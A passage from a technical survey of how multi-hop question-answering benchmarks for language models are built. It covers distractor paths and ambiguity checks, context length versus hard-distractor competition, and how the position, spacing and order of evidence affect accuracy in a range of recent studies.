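Renaming and splitting more than doubled the BNR and lowered the current models' accuracy by only two points. The experiment tested those two changes only together, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from invented names alone. Either kind of competing path then added nearly 30 points, and using both added about five more.

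The gains seem to have come from deletions of earlier facts. A model can't have memorized an invented answer, so deleting the last fact should almost always make it wrong. Of the 73 questions, 39 have two hops, 23 have three and 11 have four, and on that mix the last-hop deletions alone would give a BNR of about 41%. The remaining 17 points of the 57.9% must come from deletions of earlier facts, which means about 29% of those deletions have to change the answer. For the version with both kinds of competing path, the same calculation puts that share at about 85%.

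This rough estimate assumes that last-hop deletions always succeed and that the models were equally accurate on long and short questions. It suggests that invented names protect the last hop, while the earlier hops depend mostly on competing paths for protection.

The Strict and Flexible versions differ by less than two points in BNR, too little to matter with 73 questions. But Strict paths were harder for the older models, which averaged 25% with them and 34% with Flexible ones. A designer who tested only GPT-4o might have concluded that the task was nearly impossible, because its score fell from 68.5% without competing paths to 16.4% with both kinds. Gemini 3.6 Flash fell only from 94.5% to 89.0%.

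Models that get these questions wrong usually follow one of the planted competing paths. On the full set of 790 rebuilt questions, 64% to 70% of each current model's wrong answers exactly matched the end of one of these paths. Those answers made up 11% to 20% of each model's responses. The rebuilt questions also separate the three models better. Their scores were within 2.6 points of each other on the original questions, but the gap was 15 points on the rebuilt ones.

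### Whether competing paths inflate the BNR

Deleting part of the gold evidence can leave a competing path intact. If someone deletes the sentence saying that Liam is Evan's son, the nephew's path is still complete, so a model may follow it to West Museum. Under the BNR, this counts as evidence that the model needed the deleted sentence, but the model might still have answered "Harbor Museum" if the nephew's path had not been in the text.

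It could only have done so by guessing, since the remaining text no longer determines the answer, and the competing path is meant to block that guess. The objection is correct, though, that the BNR can't distinguish a model that noticed a missing link from one that followed the best match left in the text without noticing anything.

Much of the rise in BNR could come from having more answers to guess from, without a strong pull toward the planted answer. Each question has at least one Strict path per hop, so a two-hop question has at least three possible endings and a four-hop question at least five. A model that lost an earlier fact and chose among the endings at random would be wrong between 67% and 80% of the time, or about 71% on this mix of questions. The estimate for the version with both kinds of path was 85%, but that version has more endings than the minimum. Two benchmarks with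 different numbers of competing paths can therefore have different BNRs even if models read them in the same way.

Other results also count against the idea that leftover false chains alone produce the high BNR. The audit left the false chains in FalseCoTQA and Plausible Distractors in place, and BNR was below 50% on both. Those benchmarks use real entities, so models may have answered some questions correctly from memory. In the rebuilt MuSiQue, each deletion removes a whole passage, which sometimes also contains part of a competing path.

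Correct answers to the rebuilt questions usually depended on the gold passages in particular. About 6% stayed correct after a gold passage was deleted, compared with 90% to 93% after a similar amount of background text was deleted.

A more direct test would let the model reply that the text doesn't give the answer. A model that tracks the evidence would give that reply after a deletion, while one that follows the nearest match would name West Museum. Tao and colleagues didn't offer that reply, and they counted matches with planted answers only when the model had the full text.

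### When a distractor is also correct

The most serious risk in adding distractors is that one may create a second correct answer. Wan and colleagues give an apparently unintended example when describing their generator: "What film was adapted from the book written by Frank Herbert?" The gold evidence says that Herbert wrote *Dune* and that *Dune* became the 2021 film. The distractors for the first fact include "Isaac Asimov wrote *Foundation*" and "Frank Herbert wrote *Dune Messiah*".

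The Asimov sentence is harmless because the question isn't about Asimov. The other sentence is true (Doherty's *Should Denis Villeneuve Make More Dune Sequels?* lists *Dune Messiah* as the first of Herbert's five sequels), so "the book written by Frank Herbert" now describes two books.

If only *Dune* leads to a film in the text, a careful reader can still find the intended answer by checking both books. But the program also makes distractors for the second fact by swapping in other books and films. If one of these distractors links *Dune Messiah* to a different film adaptation, the text contains two complete paths with the same starting point and relations, but only one answer counts as correct. The example comes from a description of the method, so it doesn't show how often this happened in the finished test.

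Inventing the names would not help. If a text says that an invented author wrote two books, the reader has to accept both. What matters is which parts of the gold fact the distractor keeps. Here are the options for "Ines Corvo studied at Tellmouth College":

| Kept | Distractor | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The relation | Pell Arden studied at Quenby College | Safe, as long as Arden didn't also design the lighthouse |
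| The person | Ines Corvo taught at Quenby College | Safe, as long as teaching there doesn't imply studying there |
| The person and the relation | Ines Corvo studied at Quenby College | A second correct college |

The last kind of change can also produce a contradiction. If a college has only one head, "Ruth Okafor runs Tellmouth College" conflicts with the gold evidence, and the question has no clear answer.

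Ambiguity is especially dangerous because it can lower accuracy and raise the BNR, both of which make a benchmark look better. Suppose the text says that Corvo studied at both colleges, and a model answers "Dov Marchetti". When the sentence about Tellmouth College is deleted, the model correctly follows the other path and answers "Ruth Okafor", so the deleted sentence counts as necessary in the BNR. Another model that answers "Ruth Okafor" from the full text is marked wrong, which makes the question look harder.

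Some designers allow several correct answers instead of preventing them. *DeepAmbigQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes questions such as which actor from the film *Heat* has won an Academy Award. More than one film has that title, and the model has to give the complete set of answers. This tests whether a model finds everything that fits, a different skill from choosing the one path that matches.

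### Checking that a distractor is wrong

A competing relation is safe if it doesn't entail the required relation, meaning that it can hold when the required relation doesn't. "Translated" is a safe competitor to "wrote", because a person can translate a book without having written it. "Co-wrote" is arguably unsafe, and "has on permanent exhibition" is certainly unsafe as a competitor to "displays".

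Some cases are less clear. A team often plays some of its playoff games at home, so the paragraph about Maple Leaf Arena doesn't rule it out as the Maineiacs' home arena. The intended answer is still correct because another paragraph explicitly identifies where the team played its home games. Bhuiya and colleagues inspected all 132 examples in which they had changed an ordinary word such as "home", and discarded 13 as contradictory. They found no contradictions in a sample of 100 of the 547 examples in which they had changed a name, but acknowledge that their method can't guarantee there are none.

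Flexible paths carry a similar risk. Suppose Liam wrote a second manuscript, which a museum stores but does not display. "The manuscript that Evan's son wrote" then fits both manuscripts, though only one is on display. Tao and colleagues reject any Flexible path that makes the question ambiguous in this way.

When a program has all the facts, it can repeat the chain generator's uniqueness check on the full text, and test each bridge description as well:

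```
check(question, gold, distractors, answer):
    found = every answer that solve(question, gold + distractors) returns
    if found is not exactly {answer}: reject
    for each bridge description in the question:
        if more than one entity fits it: reject
```

The second test would have caught *Dune Messiah* even if the text never mentioned a film of it.

*HiddenPathQA* (2026) applies the same principle to multiple-choice questions that follow paths of two to six hops through Wikidata. When the correct answer is a single entity, the wrong options are entities of the same type that lie within three links of the path but don't satisfy its relations. The program also discards a question if a single Wikidata relation with the same meaning as the path connects the start to the answer. *HiddenPathQA* describes the wrong options as provably wrong, but the proof relies on Wikidata, and a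 fact missing from Wikidata may still be true. An invented world avoids this problem because it contains only the facts its designer wrote.

Searching for matching text takes less work but catches fewer bad distractors. Gao and Marttinen discard any distractor that contains the correct answer, so that it can't support that answer by accident. The sentence about *Dune Messiah* would pass this check if the answer were "the 2021 film". Gao and Marttinen therefore also discard distractors that make the question ambiguous, which requires some judgement of what the text means.

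Distractors should also look like the gold evidence. Jiang and Bansal noticed that the titles they gave to planted paragraphs appeared nowhere else in the text, so a model could have learned to ignore any paragraph with such a title. To remove this cue, they added the real article with the same title for each planted paragraph. Their models did equally well with or without this step, so the models apparently hadn't learned the cue, but a later model might.

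Bhuiya and colleagues' fake paragraphs come from GPT-4, while the gold ones come from Wikipedia, so a model could identify the fakes by their style. In CRiT-QA, a language model writes both, but Yun and colleagues still warn that models might exploit traces of the generator. In the rebuilt MuSiQue, the new sentences stand out from the old passages because only they mention the people in the question. A model can use this to find the relevant sentences, but not to distinguish the gold path from the competing paths, because a program inserted both.

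Because a model does much of the writing and checking, people need to read a sample. Tao and colleagues drew 100 of their 790 rebuilt MuSiQue questions at random, keeping the proportions of two-hop, three-hop and four-hop questions. Two annotators saw each question, its answer, the text, the gold evidence and the competing sentences, but no model responses. They judged whether the evidence supported the answer and whether each competing relation failed to support it.

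The annotators agreed on 95 questions, accepting 93 and rejecting two. A third person accepted the five they disagreed on, so 98 of the 100 were accepted. In both rejected questions, a pronoun in the gold evidence referred to the wrong person, and the annotators found no competing path that led to the correct answer. Faults at this rate could explain only a small part of the models' errors and almost none of the rise in BNR from 27% to 94%.

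All 50 questions sampled from the long-document version passed, after a third person settled one disagreement. With a sample that small, the true fault rate could still be as high as 6%. The long-document version probably did better than the rebuilt MuSiQue because Tao and colleagues rewrote the text around each insertion and named the people and places explicitly. In the rebuilt MuSiQue, the new sentences sit among unchanged old ones, so "he" or "this city" can seem to refer to the wrong person or place.

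## How many distractors and how much text

Adding distractors to a question also makes the text longer. If a model answers the lighthouse question correctly from five sentences but not from a hundred, it may have mistaken some of the new sentences for the gold evidence, or it may do worse on longer texts in general.

The remedy is to keep the length and the number of passages fixed while replacing hard distractors with unrelated text. Here are three possible versions of the lighthouse text, all with sentences of about the same length.

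| Version | Gold sentences | Hard distractors | Unrelated sentences | Hard share of distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 15 | 12% |
| B | 3 | 17 | 0 | 100% |
| C | 3 | 2 | 95 | 2% |

A and B are the same length but differ in competition. A and C have the same number of hard distractors but differ in length, so the share of hard distractors also changes. No design can keep both the number and the share constant as a text grows.

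Hop counts raise the same problem, because a longer chain needs more text. In the logic proofs of *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), proof depth and text length had a correlation of 0.97. The researchers first attributed nearly all the errors to length and found no clear effect of depth. When they asked questions of several depths about the same text, they found that depth and length mattered to a similar degree.

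### Exchanging hard passages for unrelated ones

In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) compared A and B on questions from SQuAD, which are single-hop. Each text had 20 passages of about 50 words, one of them gold. In the hard version, the other 19 were the top results of BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with a query. The control version replaced 15 of those 19 with passages from far down the ranking. No distractor contained the answer.

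The test used two small models, Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Phi-2's F1 was 70.4 with the gold passage alone, 45.9 with 19 hard distractors and 51.6 after the exchange. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 68.3, 38.7 and 45.5. The length barely changed, so the gains of about six and seven F1 points must come from the replacement text competing less with the gold passage.

The exchange recovered only about 23% of the lost F1 for each model. Four hard distractors stayed in the text and may have caused much of the remaining loss, so it cannot be attributed to length alone. The result also depends on passage length. With 80-word passages, Qwen's F1 gain shrank to two points and its exact-match gain disappeared.

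### The first few hard distractors

*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) varied the share of hard distractors from 0% to 100% at six fixed lengths, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Three of its question sets are single-hop (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA), and the fourth is HotpotQA. Hard distractors were BM25 results that a language model had checked for the answer. The rest of the text was either random Wikipedia passages or a repeated filler text beginning "The grass is green. The sky is blue." Each setting used 200 questions.

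A small share of hard distractors caused most of the harm. On Natural Questions at 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.0% with filler alone, 72.5% when hard distractors made up a tenth of the distracting text, and 62.0% when they made up all of it. The first tenth therefore caused 58% of the total loss, compared with the 10% it would have caused if every hard distractor did equal harm.

In a 128,000-token context, though, a tenth is about a hundred hard distractors, since the passages are 100 to 150 tokens long and about a thousand of them fit. With about ten hard distractors (1%), the same model still scored 85.5%.

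Gao and colleagues explain the curve by attention, the mechanism that assigns a weight to each earlier token when a model produces the next one. The weights sum to 1, so anything that draws weight leaves less for the gold passage. They write the gold passage's weight as

α(*p*) = 1 / (1 + (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb* + *c*)

where *p* is the share of hard distractors. The other terms are measured relative to the gold passage: *a* is the pull of the distractors if none are hard, *b* is their pull if all are hard, and *c* is the pull of everything else, such as the question.

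In the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that do most to locate relevant text, a hard distractor token drew about 340 times as much attention weight as a filler token. At that ratio, hard distractors would take 77% of the attention weight given to all distractors when they make up 1% of distractor tokens, and 97% when they make up 10%, so adding more changes little. But the filler was a repeated sentence, which is unusually easy to ignore, so the ratio is weak evidence about hard distractors among ordinary passages.

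That comparison matters most for multi-hop questions. These are the HotpotQA scores at 128,000 tokens, in percent.

| Distractors | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated filler only | 70.0 | 68.5 | 90.0 |
| Filler with 10% hard | 47.5 | 35.0 | 76.0 |
| Random passages only | 49.0 | 24.5 | 69.0 |
| Random passages with 10% hard | 43.5 | 21.0 | 67.0 |
| Hard only | 48.0 | 19.0 | 69.5 |

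Most of the loss came from replacing a repeated filler sentence with real text of any kind. Hard distractors therefore appear very harmful when compared with filler. Compared with random passages, they made almost no difference to two of the models and lowered the third's score by about five points. The effect was larger on the single-hop sets, where going from all random to all hard passages at the same length lowered the 80B model's scores by 11 to 16 points. The same change lowered its HotpotQA score by 10 points at 64,000 tokens, so hard distractors can matter for multi-hop questions too. At 128,000 tokens, random text alone had already lowered the score.

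The way hard distractors were chosen may also have weakened their effect on HotpotQA. The check removed passages that contained the answer, but a remaining passage could still supply an earlier hop. For example, a search for text related to the lighthouse question could return a second article saying that Corvo designed the lighthouse, which would help the model.

Gao and colleagues also tested the effect of removing passages from a contaminated text. They started with about 131,000 tokens, 20% hard distractors and 80% random passages, and removed only random passages until 27,000 tokens were left. Accuracy rose even though every hard distractor remained. Starting instead with 80% hard distractors and removing only those gave nearly identical gains down to 47,000 tokens. The hard-distractor version did better only at the end, when almost no hard distractors remained. Length and competition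 from hard distractors therefore both matter, and which appears to matter more depends on the starting text.

### Whole documents and model-written distractors

*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) uses whole documents as distractors. It takes 270 questions about long PDFs and adds two or four documents of 10 to 40 pages each, either on the same topic as the source or unrelated to it. The unrelated documents are on-topic distractors reused from other questions, which makes the two groups alike in style and length. Some questions combine information from different parts of a document, but none requires more than one document, so the benchmark does not test hops between documents.

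GPT-5-mini answered 76.3% of questions correctly with the source alone, 74.8% with four unrelated documents added, and 70.7% with four related ones. The gap between related and unrelated documents was statistically significant when Luo and colleagues pooled the results for two and four documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash showed no consistent gap, and Grok 4.3 showed one only with four documents. The median text was also 11% longer with two related documents than with two unrelated ones, and the difference was 6% with four. These length differences could explain part of an effect of only three or four points.

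The drops in Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, are far larger. They added distractors to 11 datasets, most of which test something other than multi-hop questions, such as mathematics or the use of software tools. One of the exceptions is MuSiQue, with these scores:

| Model | No added distractor | Random document | Random chat history | Hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
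| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 72.3 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 70.0 | 68.0 | 60.4 | 16.2 |

Unrelated text barely changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, but hard distractors lowered it by 50 points. DeepSeek-R1's score fell by 11 points with a random document and by 13 with hard distractors. An average over these models would not show that their weaknesses differ.

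A language model wrote the hard distractors after seeing each question. The paper's main text doesn't mention matching lengths across conditions. A filter removed distractors that might help, but a distractor can also lower a score by making a second answer defensible. A drop as large as Gemini's is reason to read a sample of the distractors before concluding that the model reasons badly.

Lee and colleagues also sorted their distractors into five groups by similarity to the question, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text). As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer chains of thought. The groups pooled random documents, chat histories and hard distractors, so the most and least similar groups probably differ in the type of distractor as well as in similarity. Distractor length can't explain the longer chains of thought, because the models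 wrote slightly less, if anything, when the distractors were longer.

### Longer text without competition

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to remove all competition with the evidence. They put the evidence first, the question last, and up to 30,000 tokens of essays or blank space in between. The tasks were school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions, programming, and adding up three values from a list of 50. None is a multi-hop reading test, though the addition task requires several facts.

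In a separate run, each model had to recite the evidence and the question word for word. Llama 3.1 8B could do this for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems at 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy on those problems was 24.2% lower than with the short text. So the model could find the evidence and still fail to use it.

In one of their examples of such a failure, 25,000 blank spaces separate the facts x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46 from the question. The model correctly writes that x2 equals 100, but three steps later it concludes that x3 can't be determined because the value of x2 is unknown.

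Accuracy also fell when the researchers masked the padding so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. With the mask, the long text only added distance between the two. Moving the evidence to just before the question didn't help either.

The results for larger models are less alarming. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost no points on the sums, 1 on the multiple-choice questions, 3.1 on programming and 7 on mathematics. Gemini improved by 6.2 points on mathematics. However, Claude 3.5 fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on the multiple-choice questions. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so it probably often failed to choose an option. Claude's published results for the sums and for programming are identical, including the baseline, which looks like a copying error.

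Gao and colleagues ran tests in which the only added text was a repeated sentence. Qwen3-Next 80B, a newer model, scored 88.5% on HotpotQA with 4,000 tokens and 90.0% with 128,000, and lost at most 1.5 points between those lengths on each of the three single-hop sets. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 86.5% to 70.0% on HotpotQA. Length alone clearly hurts some models, but 32 times as much text of this kind had little effect on the larger model's scores on these questions.

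*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) also found little effect of length. In its tasks, a model processes many separate items in one prompt. Adding the same filler to every item more than doubled the text but left success rates broadly similar. However, the filler sat between markers that labelled it as irrelevant context, so the models had been told what to skip.

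The evidence on reasoning models is less reassuring. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a few hundred tokens of extra text cut the average length of Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer prompts cut it by half. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, accuracy fell mainly on the medium and hard ones. Lee and colleagues found that similar distractors lengthen reasoning, so the two effects may partly cancel in a long text with many such distractors. A multi-hop test that records reasoning length as well as the answer could help separate them.

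### What fills a long synthetic test

The repeated filler comes from *RULER* (2024), a set of synthetic tests that can be generated at any length. Its multi-hop task, variable tracking, places statements such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 at different points in the text. The model has to list every variable with the value 12345. The designer can make the task harder by lengthening the chain or adding chains with other values.

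The extra chains make the task harder and also remove a shortcut. If the text has only one chain, every variable in it has the right value, so a model can list them all without following any links. A second college head removes a similar shortcut in the lighthouse text.

*BABILong* (Kuratov and colleagues, 2024) scatters the sentences of bAbI's short stories through the text of published books. The padding is natural prose, but a sentence like "Mary went to the kitchen" may stand out from a nineteenth-century novel by its style. A model can use this difference to find the evidence, though it still has to work out what the sentences imply together.

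*NoLiMa* (Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) deals with another cue, the words that the question shares with the evidence. One hidden sentence says that a character named Stuart has been vegan for years. The question is which character can't eat brandade, a dish made with salt cod. A search for "brandade" finds nothing, so the model has to know what the dish contains and connect that to Stuart's diet. NoLiMa calls this a two-hop question, but only one of the facts is in the text. The other comes from the model's parametric knowledge, so deleting text can't show whether the model needed that fact.

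### A two-hop test of up to a million characters

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, built a test in which the text contains both facts needed for the answer and the distractors are deliberately easy. They wrote ten two-hop questions by hand and had a language model generate 66,834 one-sentence distractors that couldn't be confused with the evidence. For each trial, a program shuffles distractors into a text of the chosen length and inserts the two evidence sentences at random places. The model must answer and cite the numbers of the lines it used.

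In one example, the gold sentences say that Himalaya Inc. launched a smart wearable called FitBand and that Himalaya Inc. is based in Mumbai. The question is which smart wearable a company based in Mumbai launched.

At 10,000 characters (about 2,000 tokens), every leading model tested gave the right answer with the right citations in at least 98% of trials. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash kept their answer accuracy at 98% or above up to 1 million characters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 93% and 100% up to 700,000 characters, and the longest texts didn't fit in its context window.

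These scores show that length alone doesn't necessarily make a current model fail, even when it has to find two separate facts, but the model may not have joined those facts. If FitBand is the only smart wearable in the text, a model can answer without using the fact about where the company is based. It can also cite both lines correctly by matching "smart wearable" and "Mumbai" to the question. Banerjee and colleagues chose easy distractors so that any failure would be due to length, but this also makes a correct answer only weak evidence of multi-hop reasoning.

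They also adapted NoLiMa, using the original hidden sentences in texts of the same lengths. The table gives the percentage of two-hop questions answered correctly when they prompted for an answer only.

| Model | 10,000 characters | 100,000 | 500,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 100 | 88 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 56 | 38 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88 | 81 | 38 | Too long |

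Each figure is based on only 16 cases, so one answer changes it by about six percentage points, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's decline is too large to be chance. At 1 million characters, the model scored 100% on the matching one-hop questions, which use the same hidden sentence and amount of text but ask about "fish-based meals" instead of brandade. Length seriously reduced its accuracy only when it also had to supply a fact about the dish.

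Another version adds that fact to the text, so the model can cite both pieces of evidence. GPT-4o cited the sentence about the character 71% of the time and the sentence about the food only 21% of the time. This may not be a reading failure, since a model that learned what brandade is in training doesn't need the second sentence. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also tested false statements, such as that falafel contains minced lamb. GLM-5.2's accuracy fell only from 79% to 72%, while GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 28% to 8%.

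Asking for citations can change the answers. In the NoLiMa version, it raised the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 points on texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy at most lengths. Scores from prompts that require citations are therefore not directly comparable with scores from prompts that don't.

### What a designer should report

Hard distractors making up 10% of the distracting text amount to about three passages in Gao and colleagues' shortest texts and about a hundred in their longest, so a reader needs the token count, the number of hard distractors and their share of the distracting text. Because models split text into tokens differently, the designer should also name the tokenizer (the program that does the splitting) or give the length in characters.

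A benchmark's description should also state what kind of unrelated text it uses. Qwen3-Next 80B scored 21 points lower on HotpotQA at 128,000 tokens when the unrelated text was random passages instead of repeated filler, with no hard distractors in either version.

"Hard" also meant different things in these experiments: a high BM25 rank, a shared topic confirmed by a person, or text that a language model wrote to mislead. For multi-hop questions, a single similarity score doesn't show which hop a distractor competes with. A search on the lighthouse question might return 20 passages about lighthouses and none about a rival college, which would let a model guess the last hop. Designers should measure similarity separately for each hop and count the complete competing paths.

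A sufficient description of a three-hop test might be 32,000 tokens in 256 passages of equal length, with 3 gold passages, 12 hard distractors (5% of all distractors) and 241 random Wikipedia passages. Each hop has four hard distractors, chosen by BM25 rank against that hop's question, and the hard distractors include one complete competing path per hop. Another researcher could then double the length and state whether the number of hard distractors (12) or their share of all distractors (5%) stayed the same.

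## Where the evidence is placed

Two versions of a test can have the same length and distractors but place the gold evidence differently. The designer chooses the position of each fact, the distance between facts, and whether the facts appear in the order of the reasoning steps.

Here are four layouts of a 20-sentence lighthouse text. The numbers give the place of each gold sentence.

| Layout | Corvo designed the lighthouse | Corvo studied at Tellmouth | Marchetti runs Tellmouth | Change from A |
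|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 4 | |
| B | 16 | 17 | 18 | Position |
| C | 2 | 10 | 18 | Distance |
| D | 4 | 3 | 2 | Order |

Only B changes a single factor. Spreading facts out always moves some of them, so two facts in C also have new positions. D uses the same three positions as A, but the sentence with the answer moves from fourth to second. Reversing the order in C would move the answer further, from near the end of the text to near the start. Several of the studies below changed two of these factors at once, which explains some of their disagreements.

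### Lost in the middle

The best-known result, from the 2023 preprint *Lost in the Middle*, is about position alone. Liu and colleagues moved the one document containing the answer to different places among distractors. Models did best when that document was near the beginning or end and worst when it was in the middle.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* that GPT-3.5 lost more than 20 points in such tests, and they repeated the experiment with newer models. They placed the gold document at five positions among 20 and used 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between the best and worst position was 6.8 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 points for GPT-5.2. With 500 questions, a two-point gap across five positions could be mostly chance. Some gaps were larger in other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic.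 Scores varied less across positions when the DeepSeek models reasoned at length before answering.

Part of this improvement may come from an easier test, because Li and colleagues used random documents as distractors, whereas Liu and colleagues used search results for the question. Both studies used single-hop questions, so neither shows what happens when a model needs several facts from different places.

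In *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024) extended the test to HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Ignoring order, two facts can occupy 190 pairs of positions among 20 documents, and four facts can occupy 4,845 sets of positions. Baker and colleagues tried eight or nine layouts per question type, five of them with the gold documents next to each other. GPT-3.5 and MPT-7B generally did better when the gold documents were adjacent than when they were separated. But the adjacent and separated layouts also put the documents at different positions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance.

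### The weakest-link study

Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, tried to separate the two. They tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each question came with 18 documents, two of them gold, divided by position into first, middle and last groups of six. They used 1,246 questions from MuSiQue and 402 from NeoQA, a multiple-choice test about invented news events.

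In one experiment, both gold documents were in the same group, between one and five places apart. On MuSiQue, changing the distance between them changed accuracy by 1.9 points on average, while moving both to a different group changed it by 8.3. Ministral-8B's accuracy fell the most, by almost 15 points between the first group and the last.

A second experiment put the two gold documents in different groups. Ministral-8B had scored 29.7% with both in the first group and 18.7% with both in the middle. With one in each, it scored 21.5%, closer to the lower score than to the two scores' average of 24.2%. Zhang and colleagues call this the weakest-link effect, because the fact the model is most likely to overlook limits how reliably it can complete the chain.

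The extra loss in this second result could also have come from distance, because documents in different groups were always at least six places apart. But Qwen2.5-14B scored 28.2% with both gold documents in the middle group, 27.6% with both in the last group, and 27.7% with one in each. Separating the documents therefore made almost no difference to its score, which supports the explanation based on position.

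The strength of the effect varies between datasets. On MuSiQue, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 30.5% when the evidence was split between the first and middle groups, below its score for either group alone. But on 2WikiMultiHopQA's "compositional" questions, splitting the evidence between the first group and another always gave a score closer to the average of the two groups' scores than to the lower one.

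Position within a group can also affect accuracy, so accuracy doesn't always change in the group-to-group steps that Zhang and colleagues suggest. On the same 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 33.7% with gold documents at positions 1 and 7, but 24.6% with them at positions 6 and 12. In both layouts, the gold documents were the same distance apart and in the same groups.

### Telling the model where to look

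Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the models were failing to find the facts or to combine them. They added an instruction that began "The answer is in Document X and Document Y", with the correct document numbers filled in.

On MuSiQue, this raised accuracy by 4.8 to 11.5 points when the evidence was in the last group, by up to 12.1 points when it was in the middle, and by only 1.7 to 7.3 points when it was in the first group. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models could often join the facts once they had found them.

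They acknowledge that the instruction not only points to overlooked text but also narrows 18 candidate documents to two. The gains are therefore an upper limit on the accuracy lost by failing to find the evidence. Models also made errors for other reasons. Given only the two gold documents, no model answered more than 45% of the MuSiQue questions correctly. The scoring was strict, and counting any response that contained the answer or shared words with it would have added roughly 8 to 15 points, but many errors would remain.

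Position had much less effect on NeoQA. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can look up each fact independently, while a MuSiQue chain breaks if the model misses the first fact. They note that the multiple-choice format may also have reduced the effect. The distractors mattered too. They came from the same invented series of events as the evidence, and when they were replaced with articles from other series, Qwen2.5-7B scored 62.3% with the evidence in the first group and 58.5% with it in the last. A designer's choice of distractors can therefore hide a position effect.

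Longer reasoning reduced the problem. Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B in thinking mode did about as well with distractors present as with the gold documents alone, though on NeoQA it produced about six times as much text as in its ordinary mode. Some position effect probably remained on MuSiQue, because pointing to the evidence still helped this model more in the last group (4.8 points) than in the first (2.6 points).

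The largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues found only small position effects in much larger models. Nobody has shown that the weakest-link effect is a serious problem for the leading models of late 2026.

### Conflicting results on distance

By contrast, Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025), in *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, found that accuracy generally fell as the distance between gold documents grew, though less for models trained on MuSiQue. They put the document for the last hop at the end of a MuSiQue text and inserted zero to five distractors between each pair of neighbouring gold documents.

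Their layout also changes the positions of the earlier facts. In a set of 20 documents, the three lighthouse facts would be at positions 18, 19 and 20 without gaps, but at 8, 14 and 20 with gaps of five documents. Two facts have moved towards the middle, so position could explain some or all of the loss.

The two studies also differ on which end of the text is better for evidence, although both tested Qwen2.5 models on MuSiQue. Zhang and colleagues usually got higher scores with evidence at the beginning, while Huang and colleagues got higher scores with evidence at the end. One difference is that Zhang and colleagues put the question before the documents and Huang and colleagues put it after them, so in both studies scores were higher when the evidence was near the question. Closeness to the question can't fully explain the results, because the question came last in NeoQA and Qwen2.5-7B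 still did better with evidence at the beginning when the distractors came from other series. Designers should still keep the question in one place and report where it is.

Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, studied distance in 6,550 questions about long, naturally occurring texts. They measure how spread out the evidence is with this formula:

Dispersion = (non-evidence tokens between the first and last evidence) / (all non-evidence tokens)

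If all 20 lighthouse sentences are the same length, layouts A, B and D have a dispersion of 0. In layout C, 14 of the 17 non-gold sentences lie between the first and last gold sentences, so dispersion is 0.82. Moving the middle fact from place 10 to place 3, or changing the order of the gold sentences within the same places, would leave it at 0.82, because dispersion measures only the share of non-gold text between the first and last gold sentences.

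Four models from 2026 scored lower when evidence was more dispersed, even after Qin and colleagues adjusted for length and other differences. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of dispersion within a dataset was associated with a drop of only 1.1 points. The same move in text length was associated with a drop of 2.0 points when dispersion was high and 1.1 points when it was low. Because these correlations come from comparing different questions, Qin and colleagues suggest testing for cause by varying the surrounding text while keeping the evidence and the reasoning fixed.

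In texts of about 20 documents, the evidence is stronger for a position effect than for a separate distance effect. This may not hold for every task. *KEEP-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models preserve evidence when they compress a text, reports no consistent effect of absolute position.

### Facts in the wrong order

In *Unleashing Multi-Hop Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models*, Yu, Kim and colleagues (2024) found a large effect of document order. They removed all distractors from MuSiQue questions and gave four small models the gold documents in every possible order. F1 differed by at least 10 points between the best and worst orders, and by up to 26 points on the longer chains.

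However, they identified the best and worst orders afterwards, by checking how likely the model was to answer correctly with each one. This method would find a gap even if order affected answers at random. It would also find larger gaps for longer chains, because four documents have 24 orders and two documents have only two. The experiment shows that order can change an answer, but not that putting the documents in the order of reasoning is best.

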